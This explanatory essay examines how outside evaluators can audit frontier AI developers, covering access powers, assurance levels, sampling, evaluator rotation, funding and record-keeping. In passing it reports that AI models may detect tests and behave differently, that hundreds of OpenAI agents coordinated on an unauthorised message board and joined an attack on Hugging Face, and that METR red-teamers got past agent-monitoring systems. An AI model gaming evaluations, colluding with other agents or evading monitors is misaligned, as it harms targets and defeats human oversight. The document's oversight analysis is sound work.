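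The European Union has the broadest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. An evaluator appointed this way would not need the developer's invitation, but would start out knowing much less about the company than someone who had worked there for months. The AI Office already receives technical help from METR.

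#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

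Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts do not establish who is right, and they may be partly compatible. An employee can have permission to work with an evaluator and still share something that the permission did not cover. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, colleagues who cannot tell what was permitted may decide to send evaluators only approved documents. Developers could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing with each evaluator what staff may discuss, and by telling the evaluator about any dispute before disciplining anyone.

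### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both be "independent" and differ enormously in what the auditor saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can see and judge | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier developers |
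| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the whole company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the audit level, an auditor might examine a model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company used its computing power and records of its decisions, and might also interview staff. METR's acceleration assessment does not fit neatly into one level. METR saw much non-public information, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but it studied a single question and relied on Anthropic's own measurements.

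The last row is a reason for caution about all the others, because if only AAL-4 can rule out serious deception, no audit available today can rule out that a developer is lying consistently. FDA investigators found torn records under a staircase at Intas because they could walk around the plant. An evaluator who has to request each file by name is less likely to find something the company has hidden.

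Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the organisation as well as its models, because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Evidence from company auditing only partly supports this. PCAOB criticism seems to have made auditors test controls better, but auditors also say it leads to box-ticking, and a similar body for AI could have both effects. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if governments adopted it.

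### Choosing what to inspect

Researchers have been able to compare audit and factory inspections with restatements, recalls and injuries. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a developer's models can change several times before an outcome that is slow to appear can be observed. Applying lessons from the older fields to AI therefore means arguing by analogy. A developer could provide some evidence by planting known flaws in a model or its safeguards and counting how many the evaluators find, although planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

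Fairly good evidence supports choosing inspection targets unpredictably. Partners in large audit firms put extra effort into the client they expected internal inspectors to choose, and in Bhaskar's experiment students made worse decisions about the client that inspectors would probably ignore. An AI developer has only a few important models, so an evaluator can hardly surprise it by choosing one. The evaluator could instead choose training runs, internal uses or release decisions without warning.

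The sample does not need to be large. Suppose a developer had skipped a required safety check in one of every ten training runs. An evaluator who picked 20 runs at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one skipped check, but the chance could be zero if the developer picked the runs, because it could leave out the ones with skipped checks.

The drawback of random sampling, as with factory inspections in Gujarat, is that most of the sampled work is sound. An embedded evaluator could choose part of the sample at random and the rest from complaints, near-misses and odd results. Neither method would work if the company could refuse the evaluator's requests without consequence, because it might refuse the ones that mattered. At a minimum, evaluators should publish how many requests the company refused.

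Inspecting AI also raises a problem that auditors never had, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness), however little warning its developers had. Records of ordinary work are less likely to be distorted this way. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in August, they obtained more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts of the agents' activity. They established from these, according to TechFeed, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. A questionnaire to OpenAI's staff would probably not have produced those numbers.

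### Familiar faces and scarce experts

Embedding evaluators in an AI laboratory conflicts directly with the case for rotating inspectors. Medical device plants had more recalls after repeat visits from the same FDA investigator, and Florida restaurants received more citations when a new inspector took over. An embedded evaluator is supposed to stay, because only someone who knows the company well can tell which dashboard matters or which colleague to ask. An evaluator who stays will also socialize with the people whose work is under review.

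Rotating evaluators would have bigger drawbacks in AI than in drug manufacturing. If a new evaluator needed even six months to understand a developer's systems, some of those systems might be obsolete by then. Few people have the skills to evaluate these systems, and many of them have worked for AI companies or have friends there. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, which would protect independence but make the shortage worse.

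Another difficulty with moving evaluators between developers is that they would carry secrets from one competitor to another. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the information could help rivals, so it would be unlikely to welcome an evaluator who had seen all of it and was about to start at OpenAI.

Keeping the same team and changing who checks its work would be cheaper. The device study slightly supports this, since plants seemed to have fewer recalls when an investigator returned after a colleague's visit. Anthropic already has METR, Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, and each could repeat a small sample of another's work where their skills overlap. There is so little evidence for this approach that the main reason to try it is its low cost.

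### Who pays, and who can end the visit

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Gujarat auditing experiment. False reports fell sharply after factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors, who were paid from a central fund instead. The experiment made other changes at the same time, so the effect of the fund alone is unknown.

Accenture's position is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the reformed one, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays it. Anthropic does not claim that this is ideal. Donations avoid this conflict, though donors can have loyalties of their own. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but donations may not be enough if every large developer needs a permanent team. Anthropic and Accenture alone plan to invest a combined average of at least $400 million a year.

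A compulsory fund could collect money from all large developers and assign evaluators to them. Somebody would have to run the fund and decide who was qualified. With so few qualified people, assigning them at random might mean that a biologist has to evaluate a coding agent. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the date for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

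A developer's control over access may influence evaluators more than money does. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, yet it could not have written the acceleration assessment if the company had refused it access. Evaluators who want to return have a reason to be tactful, whoever pays them. Independent funding would therefore do more good if evaluators were also guaranteed a period of access that the developer could not cut short because it disliked a finding.

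### Repeating the tests

AI evaluators can repeat a test a year later if the developer has kept a copy of the model, whereas PCAOB inspectors cannot repeat last December's stock count. An evaluator could pick a fifth of the tests in a risk report at random and repeat them, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with a fifth of the auditors' readings. If the developer did not know which tests the evaluator would choose, it would have good reason to report all of them accurately.

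Repeating a test requires computing power and sometimes access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned at a conference in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of its harness, the software that lets it act as an agent. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one, so the evaluator has to recreate both the model and the harness. Solaiman added that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

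Repeating a test exactly can show that its results were misreported, but not that the test itself was bad. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, it will probably do so again for the evaluator. METR's short attacks on the developers' monitoring systems avoid part of this problem. In March 2026, a METR employee at Anthropic spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI did the same.

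Findings like these are hard to resolve with paperwork, because when a developer says it has fixed a hole in its monitoring, the evaluator can try the same attack again. Revising a policy won't stop the attack without a real repair, and even a repair may work only until the attacker thinks of a variation. The two exercises took one or two people three weeks each, much less work than a full risk assessment. They are well suited to testing safeguards, which either stop an attack or don't, but they can't show whether a developer is right about what its models will be able to do next year.

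### Replies from the people who did the work

Of the five lessons, the idea that specialists should answer findings about their own work has the weakest evidence. No study has compared what happens when specialists reply with what happens when other people do. The Nimrod investigation suggests that a safety document can go wrong when the people who use the system are too little involved in writing it, and the FDA, in draft guidance, asks plants to identify who prepared a reply. Neither shows that more suitable authors would have improved the work.

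The argument is stronger for AI developers because their products can write the replies to inspection findings. Making up a record used to take time, which gave an auditor some reason to count the stock instead of inventing a number. A language model can produce a detailed, plausible account of a safety review in a minute, whether or not the review took place. Purolea, a small drug company, had AI agents write its procedures, and nobody there adequately reviewed them. An AI developer's staff would be better able to check such text, but they are also busier and more used to trusting the tool.

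Requiring researchers to write everything themselves would take time they could spend making models safer. Using a language model to turn their notes and test logs into readable prose may save them days. But when the language model supplies a fluent reason, a researcher can miss a mistake they would have noticed while writing.

An evaluator can recover some of that benefit by questioning the researcher, much as METR's questions exposed the error about training pressure in Anthropic's pilot report. A named researcher who has to explain a reply in conversation, without preparation, needs to understand it, no matter who drafted it. These conversations take perhaps an hour each and work only if staff believe they can answer frankly without losing their jobs.

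### The case for making developers keep records

Boeing's missing removal record shows that inspectors sometimes need more paperwork. AI developers can lose information in a similar way. If a company deletes an old model or the transcripts of its agents, nobody can later repeat the tests or reconstruct an incident. The problem is worse than in a drug plant, where inspectors can probably still examine the machine that filled last year's vials.

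Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that much of the talk about auditing is premature. She says developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence first. Competitors could then copy what works, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. The public could also see how evaluators reached their verdicts, and so tell competent evaluators from lenient ones.

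Six weeks later, METR, Cotra's employer, published an acceleration assessment that shows how hard her standard is to meet. METR explained its methods and gave its estimates with their ranges, but readers could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. That would have let somebody outside Anthropic check the redactions without revealing the details to its rivals.

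Requiring more documents does not necessarily produce more evidence. Developers can now generate compliance text with very little effort, but an evaluator still has to find time to read it. If an evaluator can examine 200 pages a day and a developer submits 10,000, the reading takes 50 working days, by which time the company may have a new model. The evaluator could have an AI model summarise the documents, but a false statement in AI-written documents could then pass into the summary without any person having considered it.

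Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require suits things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing the models themselves again after a major release or incident, with automated monitoring in between.

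Stored evidence is also a target for thieves, whoever holds it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public AI models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. This risk gives developers a legitimate reason to keep the most sensitive records in their own buildings and let evaluators read them there.

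Requiring developers to preserve evidence would probably be more useful than requiring them to explain it. They could keep copies of their models, the code and results of safety tests, samples of what their agents did and a dated record of who approved each release. Computers generate most of this during the work, so keeping it takes little of a specialist's time, and evaluators could use it to rerun tests or ask questions. Developers would still need to write justifications for the few decisions that rest on judgement, such as releasing a model after an ambiguous test. For those, a page by the person who decided is easier to question than a long document that nobody remembers writing.
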